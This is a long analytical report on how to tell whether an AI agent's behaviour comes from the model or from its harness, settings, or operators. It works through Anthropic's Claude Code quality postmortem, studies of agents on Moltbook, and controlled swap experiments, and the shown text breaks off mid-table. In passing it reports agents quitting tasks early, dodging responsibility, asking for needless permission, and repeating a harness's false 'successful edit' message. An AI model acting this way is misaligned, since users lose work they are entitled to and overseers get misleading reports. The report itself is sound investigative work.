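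In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. Anthropic makes both the harness and the model, so it could have placed the fault in either.

The earliest of the three was a change to a default. The effort level sets how long the model reasons before it answers or acts, and Claude Code sends the level to the model with each request. Anthropic had set the default to high when Opus 4.6 came out in February, but some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less delay on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on 4 March and explained the change in a dialog box. Users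 soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The next change, which Anthropic shipped on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit or called a tool. Anthropic also caches recently processed input, which makes requests in quick succession cheaper. After a long pause the cache expires, and the whole history has to be processed again. The change was meant to shorten that history by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the harness cleared reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request included an instruction for Anthropic's servers to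 keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

The agent then continued its task with no record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Discarding the reasoning also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April in version 2.1.101. The odd tool choices arose because the harness had deleted reasoning the model would have used, but someone watching such a session could easily have put them down to a careless model.

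The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". The instruction also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus models with the instruction in place, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

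### Why the changes looked like a worse model

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force, by Anthropic's account | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Users who had not chosen a level themselves |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort and the reasoning bug | As above, plus anyone who returned to an idle session |
| 7–9 April | The reasoning bug | Anyone who returned to an idle session |
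| 10–15 April | None of the three | Nobody, once they had updated |
| 16–19 April | The length limit | Users of all three models |

Two colleagues could have given different accounts of the agent on 1 April and both been right. One might have set effort to high months earlier and always started fresh sessions, while the other had left the default alone and kept sessions open overnight. When Anthropic pooled such reports, they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which the company at first found hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anyone who saw only the pooled complaints might naturally have guessed that the model had got worse.

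An investigator can use the dates to rule out causes. Opus 4.7 arrived after Anthropic had dealt with the effort default and the reasoning bug, so neither can explain a complaint about that model. A complaint from 12 April needs some other explanation, unless the user was still running old code. That is quite possible, because the bug lasted as long as the affected process, and some people keep sessions open for days. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open sessions on his own machine after closing dozens more that week. He estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, than in new ones.

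Anthropic's best evidence that the model had not gotten worse came from a comparison group: customers who call Claude directly through the API, the interface for other companies' software. They use the same models without the Claude Code harness, so they should also have noticed if the model had deteriorated. Anthropic reports that it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected.

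This is a sound design, but Anthropic published no figures from it. API customers also do different work under their own prompts, so they might not have noticed a fault that appeared mainly in long programming sessions. Although the API was described as "unaffected", it carried out the faulty instruction that Claude Code sent, so a customer who sent the same instruction every turn would presumably have had an equally forgetful agent.

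### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

The tests did detect the loss from medium effort, but Anthropic judged it acceptable and later called that decision the wrong tradeoff. The tests missed the reasoning bug because it appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and tests tend to start fresh ones. An internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and daily use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

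Many of Anthropic's staff were using a different build from the public one, and the company has since said that more of them will use exactly what customers use. An outside investigator who reinstalled Claude Code and gave it the same task would also be testing a different setup, with a new version, a fresh session and perhaps a different effort level. If the fault didn't appear, that would be only weak evidence that it had never existed.

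The original evaluations were too narrow to catch the harm from the length limit. The 3% result is also weaker evidence than it first seems, because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, say how many others it ran, or give a margin of error. Testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, though both results come from the same evaluation. Anthropic also states that the instruction hurt quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same 25-word limit might have done less harm under an older prompt.

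Such tests need the instruction's exact wording, and press reports are a poor source for it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* puts a shortened version in quotation marks, omitting the exception for tasks that need more detail. Anyone who used that version would have tested a stricter rule than the one Anthropic shipped.

### How much of the company's account an outsider can check

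All of this comes from Anthropic, the company whose product failed, and it had reasons to prefer a fault in the harness. It sells the same models through the API, where a deteriorating model would worry every customer, and it can remove a line from a prompt in a day. A platform maker that uses another company's model would have the opposite incentive. Willison's conclusion that the models "were not to blame" is based on the postmortem, so it isn't independent support.

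However, the postmortem contradicted the company's earlier statements. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible, and later that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. A company seldom reverses itself like this without having found something, so the admission deserves more weight than the earlier denials.

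Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut back on reasoning to save it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but also that the faults had specific technical causes. Both statements could be true. Lower effort uses less computing power whatever the reason for choosing it, and the reason doesn't affect whether the setting changed the agent's behaviour. It does matter for responsibility, which is a later question.

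Outsiders could have checked parts of the account at the time. Users could see the effort level and raise it. A captured request would have contained both the length limit and the instruction to discard reasoning. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the comparison with API traffic or the evaluation that showed the 3% drop.

Nolan reports that executives had pointed to the public changelog as the place where they announced changes made to reduce delays and token use. The 7 April entry records a return to high effort, but only for Team and Enterprise customers and people who reach the models through an API key or a cloud provider. It omits individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, and no entry up to 18 April adds them. The postmortem also dates the reversal to 7 April but does not distinguish between these groups. An individual subscriber who had a bad session on 12 April may therefore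 still have been on medium effort, and would need their own record to confirm the setting.

The other two changes are even harder to find. The entry for version 2.1.101, which contained the fix for the reasoning bug, lists dozens of repairs, but none describes discarded reasoning. The closest concerns context lost when a user resumed a large session, which had a different cause. The entries for 16 April don't mention the length limit. Someone who reconstructed the month from the changelog would have found the return to high effort but missed both of these changes.

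### The decline that began in February

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. InfoQ reports that she published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Over time, Claude Code had moved from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that a "stop hook" went from catching nothing in early March to catching about ten cases a day in which the agent gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. To use that count, an investigator would need to know when Laurenzo's team installed the hook, since it could not have caught anything before then.

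A commenter in the forum thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* quoted a statement in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced it from its own session logs. This weakens any explanation the model generated for the tool-call totals, but not the totals themselves, since anyone with the logs can count the calls again.

According to the audit, the depth of reasoning had already fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem. In his reply, Cherny pointed to two changes of default: a new way of budgeting reasoning on 9 February and the move to medium effort, which he dated 3 March. The second came too late to explain a decline in February. He also noted that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users, which left it out of the transcripts stored on their machines. An analyst who measured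 reasoning from those transcripts could find a decline even if the model was reasoning as much as before.

With Cherny's dates added, the 1 April settings record for an Opus 4.6 user who had never changed a setting would look like this.

| Setting | Value in force | Before | Changed by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the model may reason | The model decides | A fixed budget | Anthropic | 9 February |
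| Reasoning in local transcripts | Absent | Present | Anthropic | About 12 February, judging by the setting's name |
| Effort level | Medium | High | Anthropic | 3 or 4 March; sources differ |
| Old reasoning after an idle hour | Discarded every turn | Kept | Anthropic, by mistake | 26 March |

Anthropic's postmortem covers only the last two rows. Its account of all three changes may be correct without explaining the February complaints. Missing transcripts could explain an apparent fall in reasoning, but not a change in the order of tool calls, which the audit counted separately. The new reasoning budget and the new model that came with it are both plausible causes of that change. Separating their effects would have required running Opus 4.6 with the old budget, which Cherny says users could restore.

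Other figures from that spring are less useful because they were reported without the settings used. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of programming tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare different models and barely differ, so they aren't evidence of a decline over a month.

InfoQ also repeats, as confirmed, a Reddit user's claim that the instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. But the user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which is not the wording of the 25-word limit. Anthropic may have removed the limit and left another instruction in place. The user improved the results with a script that countered five habits at once, so the improvement doesn't show which instruction had made the results worse. A captured request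 from after 20 April would show what was in the prompt.

### Can anyone reproduce an agent's answer?

Even with good records, an investigator may not know how much a configuration change matters. *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) measured this for agents on public forums. The researchers collected about 71,000 pairs from Reddit and Moltbook, each consisting of a post and a reply that challenged it, and drew their test cases from nine communities. In each test, a model received a post and a challenge and either answered or declined to respond. The researchers changed one part of the configuration at a time, such as the model version, the provider or the policy in the prompt.

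| What they changed | Share of challenges declined |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, through the API | 12.6% to 40.5% |
| Community named in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 | From 42.7% to 97.7%, depending on the community |
| No policy to "Decline to respond", Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% to 93.5% |
| No policy to an order to answer fully, Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% to 0% |

The difference between model versions varied by forum. GPT-5.5 declined 50.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4 on a Reddit forum for idle thoughts, but only 3.3 points more often on one about building computers. An investigator who compared the versions only on the second forum would have concluded that the version change hardly mattered.

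In the study's best-known result, Claude Code declined 32% of challenges on the computer-building forum when the researchers asked for "opus" and 7% when they named Opus 4.7. In their introduction, they attribute the gap to a silent change of model version, because "opus" is an alias that can point to different versions. When they ran the test on 21 May 2026, it pointed to Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.7 had been out for five weeks, so anyone who assumed that the alias meant the newest model would have recorded the wrong one.

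An appendix, however, divides the 25 points differently, attributing only about 2.5 to the model version, about 12.5 to the Claude Code harness and about 10 to its default system prompt. This seems to conflict with another of the paper's results, that Opus 4.7 declined about equally often inside Claude Code (7%) and through the API (8%). If the harness and its prompt add more than 20 points, they should have done so there too.

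An interaction between the harness and the model version would reconcile the figures. Suppose the harness made Opus 4.6 decline far more often but had no effect on Opus 4.7. Someone who started with Opus 4.7 on the API, switched to Opus 4.6 and then added the harness would attribute most of the gap to the harness. Someone who made the same changes in the opposite order would attribute nearly all of it to the version, and both would have measured correctly. The gap could also be partly noise, because the 32% comes from 40 cases and has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The researchers treat the division as a diagnostic and don't claim that its parts are statistically separable.

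Another part of the study gives firmer evidence of an interaction between harness and prompt, with 300 cases per condition in Claude Code and 1,000 through the API. Opus 4.7 declined more often in Claude Code than through the API when the prompt included the text of the challenge (51.3% against 40.5%), but less often when the prompt mentioned a reply and withheld its text (20.0% against 35.4%).

The study shows that an agent's rate of declining depends heavily on its configuration, but its percentages would not carry over to a live agent on Moltbook. Some of the prompts asked what a typical forum user would write back, so a refusal to answer was partly a prediction that people would stay silent. The prompt that withheld the challenge also asked for a response, while the other made responding optional.

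An error during the research shows why tool logs belong in the record. The team first sent Claude Code too many requests at once, and the service began to reject them. The team's software recorded each rejection as a decision not to respond. In two Moltbook communities, about 82% of the results were these errors, until the researchers noticed and slowed the requests. From the output alone, the agent would have seemed to prefer silence. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan recommend recording the model version, the means of access, the prompt policy and the software that interprets the output.

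### Settings that users do not see

That list covers the settings an outsider might think to ask about, but a harness can contain many more. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source programming agents, each at a fixed version, and compared how they work. The study contains no performance tests, so it shows that these settings exist but not how much they affect behaviour.

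Several of them bear directly on who or what produced an act. Ten of the 13 agents can send work to more than one model. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses four, including one that scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80. If Codex CLI abandons a risky command, the cause may be the scoring model rather than the main model. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can switch to another model when they retry a failed task, so one log may contain work by several models. InfoQ reports complaints from Reddit users that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this shows only in the detailed logs.

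The available tools can change during a session too. Codex CLI rebuilds its list of tools for every request to the model. To claim that an agent could have done something else, an investigator needs the list from the moment the agent acted.

Agents also differ in how much history they keep. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, most harnesses shorten it, often by having a model write a summary. Aider overwrites the older messages with the summary, while OpenHands keeps every event and shortens only what the model receives. An investigator could therefore recover the full history from OpenHands, but might find only the summary in Aider's working state. In both cases the model acted on the shortened version, so the full history would contain facts the model no longer had.

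The programming agent Cline reads its own rule files and also those written for the rival products Cursor and Windsurf. An operator who wrote instructions for one tool may have forgotten that another also reads them. Cline and Google's Gemini CLI also let the model write standing instructions for later sessions, much as an OpenClaw agent can edit its persona file.

Tool results can also be settings. In one mode of the program Agentless, a model that calls the editing tool always receives the reply "File is successfully edited", whatever the edit. The program extracts the edits and applies them later. If the model then reported a successful edit, it would be repeating text a programmer wrote into the harness.

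Rombaut could establish all this because the code was public. The study leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source, and it leaves out Cursor and Windsurf for similar reasons. Outsiders are therefore least able to inspect the settings of some of the most widely discussed agents.

Documentation records some settings and changes, but coverage can vary even within one company. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat product, with an archive back to July 2024, which Willison used to compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 line by line. The Claude Code changelog recorded the return to high effort in April 2026 but omitted the length limit, although both defaults affected the quality of the work. One user quoted by InfoQ asked that people at least be told when the system prompt has changed.

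Anthropic has since promised to explain product decisions more fully, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier for its own staff to review. Its changelog for November 2026 records one change to built-in guidance, about which typefaces the agent should treat as good defaults. This kind of entry was missing in April, but one example doesn't show that Anthropic now lists every such change. An operator who wants to know what Claude Code sent to the model on a particular day should still save the requests.

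## Inferring the cause from public traces when the records are missing

Most people who want to explain an agent's behaviour can't see its prompt, files or logs. They can see only when an account posted, what it wrote and who appears to own it. Researchers had this problem with Moltbook in early 2026, when agents there seemed to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare humanity obsolete. Outsiders didn't know how much of this the agents had been told to do by people. Li (2026) tried to find out in *The Moltbook Illusion*, mainly from the timing of posts. The first edition of the study covered ten days, and the later one covers fourteen, with 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents.

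### A score for regular posting

The method relies on the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent at intervals. At launch, Moltbook's instructions told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person could prompt it at any moment and break the rhythm. The coefficient of variation measures how uneven the gaps between posts are:

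coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. Dividing it by the mean lets you compare an agent that posts every four hours with one that posts every twelve.

Take two invented accounts whose gaps both average 4 hours. The first has gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours. Their standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.04. The second account has gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 15.0 hours, which might be a burst of posts, a long silence and another post. The standard deviation is about 6.35 hours and the coefficient about 1.59. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it averages the squared deviations, which would give 1.83. The choice matters for accounts with few posts.)

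Li counted only posts, because agents can answer comments whenever someone mentions them. Li treated accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. An account needed at least five posts to get a score, which left 9,838 accounts, or 17.6% of the total. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% above 1.0, and the rest in between.

This appears to be the Tsinghua study that Shambaugh cited for the claim that humans posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. The figure is the share of accounts with irregular timing, calculated after leaving out more than four-fifths of all accounts. It doesn't measure activity, and irregular timing doesn't establish that a human was posing as a bot.

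Li also looked for the origin of six viral themes by finding the earliest post that contained certain keywords and checking its author's score. Li traced four themes to accounts with signs of human involvement and one to the platform's own design, and classed the sixth as mixed. Consciousness, cryptocurrency promotion and the crustacean religion "Crustafarianism" all had first authors who scored above 1.0. The fourth theme was presumably the anti-human manifestos, although their first author scored only 0.881 in the first edition. The later edition also counts a theme as human-seeded if its share of posts more than halved after a shutdown of the site, and the anti-human share had fallen from 0.43% to 0.14%.

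That rule is weak, because use of the phrase "my human" also fell by more than half, from 17.2% of posts to 7.0%. Li attributed this theme to the platform, whose instruction file suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today", and attributed the fall to an interruption in those suggestions. A fall of this size can therefore have at least two causes. The keywords are also broad. They include "awareness" and "existence", and the post that counts as the start of the consciousness theme was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

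### What the score does to well-behaved agents

According to Li, an agent wakes up, reads the site and then decides whether to post. Suppose it posts at each heartbeat with probability *p*, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). This is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75, which means the agent posts at more than three heartbeats out of four on average.

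The agents that were least selective about when to post therefore score as autonomous. An agent that posted only when it had something to add would score closer to the human end of the scale. This calculation and the scores below are this report's own and do not come from the study.

| Invented agent | Coefficient | Label under the study's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hour heartbeat | 0 | Autonomous |
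| Posts at half its heartbeats, at random | 0.71 | Mixed |
| Posts at one heartbeat in ten, at random | 0.95 | Mixed |
| Posts every four hours for three days, loses its connection for 44 hours, then posts every four hours for three more days | 1.28 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Posts only when its operator prompts it, at 08:00, 13:00 and 19:00 each day | 0.44 | Autonomous |

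Random selectivity alone never takes the coefficient above 1, so a higher score needs another explanation, but human prompting is only one possibility. An agent that responded to reasons might post several times while a topic it cared about was being discussed, then post nothing for two days. It could easily score above 1 without any human involvement.

The change from four hours to 30 minutes in the table really happened. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files in *Form Without Function* and found that the platform made it on 5 February, in the middle of the fourteen days. An agent that followed its instructions exactly could have been labelled "human-influenced" because the platform changed a default.

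Missing data also raises the score. If a researcher's collection catches each of a regular agent's posts with probability *p*, the score follows the same formula as for an agent that skips heartbeats. The study's 226,938 posts are only 78% of the 290,251 in another public dataset, which covers a slightly shorter period. If the missing posts were spread at random, a perfectly regular agent would score about 0.47, just under the limit for autonomy. The losses were probably not random, so this figure only illustrates how large the effect could be.

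The results also depend on the period examined. Li reports that the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% as a sliding window moved across the data. A longer window gives each account more time to show an irregularity, and newly registered agents raise the share.

Zerhoudi and colleagues later interpreted irregular timing differently. They calculated the coefficient for the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their 40 days of data, counting both posts and comments. Ninety-nine were irregular, with scores well above 0.7. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers concluded that the irregular accounts were automated and worked in bursts. Under the Moltbook Illusion method, the same scores would suggest the opposite.

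Replying to the study in *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts that near-exact regularity around the clock for a week shows automation, but argues that irregularity does not prove human authorship. An agent may wake off schedule because someone mentioned it, retry after hitting a rate limit, or stop because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of tokens. It may also check the site and choose not to post. This asymmetry seems right, provided "regular" means posting on the minute day and night. The threshold of 0.5 is far looser, as the operator with three daily prompts shows.

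### The shutdown as a test of the method

Li had no accounts known to be prompted or unprompted and so could not check the labels directly. The main validation came from an unplanned shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline after security researchers at Wiz found that its database was open to anyone. When the site returned, it had reset every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular scores, against a baseline of 36.9%. The interpretation is that people who were actively prompting their agents came back first, while unattended agents stayed offline until their operators noticed.

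The baseline is out of date. It matches the first edition, in which 2,877 of 7,807 accounts scored above 1.0 and three posts were enough for a score. In the larger dataset, 54.8% of accounts scored above 1.0. Using that figure reduces the difference from about 51 percentage points to 33, which is still substantial.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself can produce the result. Any account that posted both before the shutdown and just after it has a gap of about two days. As the table shows, one such gap is enough to push a perfectly regular agent above 1.0. Many accounts in the baseline have no such gap because they joined after the restart or stopped posting before the shutdown. The only gaps the study describes filtering out are those under one second. A fair test would exclude the gap caused by the shutdown, or compare the early returners with other accounts that posted on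 both sides of it.

The token reset also affected every agent. Unattended and closely supervised agents alike needed a person to reconnect them, so an early return shows that the operator was paying attention that day, but not that the operator then told the agent what to write.

Even the dates are uncertain. Li describes a shutdown of 44 hours but dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. The introduction puts the start on 1 February, which would give 44. Neither start date fits the posts from 2 February that other researchers quote, one of which opens *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026). Li's own figures include 101 comments by four accounts that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Moltbook may have been partly working, or some of the gap may have been in the data collection.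 Either would make the shutdown a much less clean experiment.

The study also checked whether accounts with irregular timing looked human-influenced in their content and ownership. It used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association between two sets of categories to 1 for a perfect one. The first edition claimed that the signals converged. For example, the owner had no Twitter followers for 18.3% of the most regular accounts and 28.5% of the most irregular, though V was only 0.11. In the later edition, V was 0.04 for both content and ownership, which means almost no association. Li then described timing, content and ownership as separate dimensions of behaviour. If they are separate, content and ownership don't support the claim that irregular timing measures human influence.

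Li acknowledges that the study was finished in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and may still contain errors. The timing method is a reasonable first attempt, but the evidence does not justify using it to label an individual account.

### What content can add

Content is most useful when an investigator can match it to a text with a known author. The phrase "my human", for example, was in the platform's instruction file, which anyone could read. General impressions of style are much weaker evidence. Language models can write absurd humour, though Li took it as a hallmark of human composition in the first Crustafarian post, with its "63 Prophet seats".

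Dates can sometimes rule out a source. Lewis points out that developers released no major new model between Moltbook's launch on 28 January and 5 February, and that models do not learn from use. If an agent accurately described Moltbook during that week, the information must have come from text it received while running, such as its files, the feed or a message from its operator. The dates don't show which text supplied the information, and the agent's tone could still have come from training.

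Researchers can also follow an unusual word from one agent to another. An agent called AI-Noon, whose harness contained Sufi traditions and prayer reminders for a Muslim household, introduced the idea of *isnād* to Moltbook on 29 January. *Isnād* is the chain of narrators that scholars use to judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. Another agent, eudaemon_0, took up AI-Noon's religious vocabulary within hours and applied *isnād* to checking software for malicious code. Lewis counted 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts that used the term. About 69% named neither agent. Among the rest, mentions of eudaemon_0 were 42 times as common as mentions of AI-Noon.

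One household's settings had probably spread into thousands of posts by agents whose operators had never written anything about *isnād*. Anyone who relied on the credits in those posts would have stopped at the wrong agent. Lewis also concludes that eudaemon_0 must have saved the idea in its memory files, but the agent could instead have picked it up again from the feed, or from its own earlier posts, each time it ran.

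Archived instruction files also let researchers compare agents' activity before and after a platform change. Zerhoudi and colleagues did this for six changes to Moltbook's files. When the platform limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Posts barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.6, so nearly all the drop was in comments and other activity. The size and type of the drop both fit the rule, which is strong evidence that the rule caused it.

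Other changes were harder to interpret. On 25 February Moltbook both introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before their posts appeared and relaxed its advice on following others. Posts per day then rose by 160%, but there is no way to tell which change caused the increase, if either did. A limit on comments in January had no visible effect. The method also works only for groups. It can show that a rule reduced commenting among new agents, but not why a particular agent commented.

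### What account data can add

Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 owners' accounts on X, nearly all linked to one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The two counts cover different populations. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, 12% of those registered, had posted or commented, so most of the agents in the Wiz figure had done neither. One person can also open several X accounts, so a separate owner's name on each agent is poor evidence that separate people were in charge.

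Timing and account data are more useful together. Li found that four accounts had produced 32.4% of all comments in the first ten days, and had posted almost all of theirs on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together, so a shared script is the obvious explanation. Several people could have run the same script, though, so the pattern is stronger evidence of common software than of a common owner.

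An account name may not identify the agent that wrote a post. Li cites a 404 Media investigation, which reported that the exposed database let people post as any agent on the site. An investigator would need the operator's own logs to show that an agent wrote a post made before the database was fixed.

### "No human prompted it" and "the agent chose it"

Even if better data and a better score could reliably show that nobody prompted an agent just before it posted, they would not show that the post was an agent choice, because a person could have written instructions days earlier that determined what the agent did.

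| | Instructions left the post open | Instructions fixed the post |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody prompted the agent at the time | It reads the feed and posts about memory: possible agent choice | It promotes a token at every heartbeat because its file contains that order |
| A person prompted the agent at the time | The operator types "post something", and the agent picks the subject: possible choice of subject | The operator dictates the text |

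Timing can at best help separate the two rows, not the columns. An agent with a fixed order to post will usually look more regular than one that is free to stay silent. In Li's data, one group of posts about minting a token called CLAW came mostly from "autonomous" accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.1% of posts in Moltbook's largest community were automated minting commands, and one of their examples is a command to mint "claw". The apparently autonomous agents may well have been carrying out somebody's standing order.

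*When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook, makes the related point that harmful activity there need not reflect an agent's own intent, because an operator can write manipulation or spam into the agent's files. But the study goes too far in concluding that the human creator determines what the agent believes and which topics it takes up. The study itself acknowledges that some operators give their agents considerable freedom, and the *isnād* case shows that topics can come from other agents.

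Very fast posting raises the same difficulty as regular posting. An agent called Dominus probably wrote the error-correction post that Li treats as the start of the consciousness theme, since Lewis cites a Dominus post with a matching title. That night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. No person could have typed it in that time, so software was posting for an account that the Moltbook Illusion method classes as human-influenced. Lewis claims that similar timing rules out human puppeteering of three other agents. The timing does rule out a person typing each comment, but an operator could have told each agent what to argue and left the software to publish. The 59 hours of activity by MJ Rathbun are limited as evidence in the same way.

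A high posting volume doesn't show what instructions led to the posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) describes an account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. That rate fits automation, but the researchers did not verify that the accounts they studied were non-human.

A public record can mislead even without any deception, as with the agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook. An outsider would have seen regular commenting, all of it ordered by the researchers. An agent that published one of the optional new posts in half its sessions, at random, would have scored 0.71, and a more selective agent would have scored higher. When sessions hit technical limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes more or less often than scheduled. Those restarts would have made the timing more irregular, which would have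 been scored as human influence, although restarting a session does not change the agent's instructions about what to write.

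## Swapping the model or the settings and measuring the difference

An investigator who can run the agent again can change the model or one setting, leave everything else alone, and measure whether the behaviour becomes more or less common, as Anthropic did with lines of Claude Code's system prompt. This tests the cause directly, so they don't have to infer it from posting times or word choice. Comparing two agents that differ in several ways doesn't isolate the cause. Rombaut points out that if the agents use different models, nobody can tell whether a difference in behaviour came from the model or the harness.

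### The basic experiment

Suppose an agent running on model A insulted someone, and its operator suspects the platform's default settings. The investigator would take these steps:

1. Write down what counts as an insult before reading any new output.
2. Restore the same files, memory and incoming messages at the start of every run.
3. Prepare a second version in which only the suspect settings differ.
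4. Run both versions many times, alternating between them so that a change at the model's provider affects both equally.
5. Report both rates, with an interval for the difference.

The second step is harder than it looks. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a proposed reporting framework for agents, separates the contributions of the model, the scaffold and the "world", which includes the workspace and the information available to the agent. On a live forum, that world changes every minute. The model can also change without the experimenter's knowledge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) had to exclude 2,000 responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

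Since a model's output is partly random, each measured rate is only an estimate. If each version runs *n* times and the behaviour occurs at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(*p₁* − *p₂*) ± 1.96 × √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*]

If model A insults people in 40% of 100 runs with default settings and in 10% of 100 runs with neutral ones, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11 points. With only 20 runs of each version, the margin would be 25 points. Small differences take far more runs to detect. Rates of 12% and 8% from 100 runs each give a difference of 4 points with a margin of 8, which is compatible with no effect. It would take about 430 runs of each version to bring that margin down to 4 points. These margins assume that the runs are independent, so they don't apply if the agent reads notes from one run during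 the next.

Rerunning the unchanged agent is a useful control. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave seven models the same 45 difficult programming tasks in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. They also reran some of the combinations. At the median, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. The tasks that only one harness passed in the first run were not the ones that only it passed in the next.

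If an investigator replays an incident once in another harness and the agent behaves well, that is weak evidence that the original harness caused the problem, because some outcomes change between runs even in the same harness. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

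### Dividing a gap between the model and the settings

Testing the model and the settings together takes four versions of the agent. These are invented rates of misbehaviour:

| | Default settings | Neutral settings |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 12% | 8% |

The agent in the incident ran model A with default settings. A colleague's well-behaved agent runs model B with neutral settings. The gap between them is 32 points, and their operators want to know how much of it comes from the model.

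One investigator starts with the colleague's agent and changes the settings first, which raises the rate from 8% to 12%. Replacing model B with model A then raises it to 40%, so this investigator attributes 4 points to the settings and 28 to the model. Another investigator replaces the model first, which raises the rate only to 10%. Changing the settings then raises it to 40%, so this investigator attributes 2 points to the model and 30 to the settings.

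| Order of swapping | Points credited to the settings | Points credited to the model |
|---|---|---|
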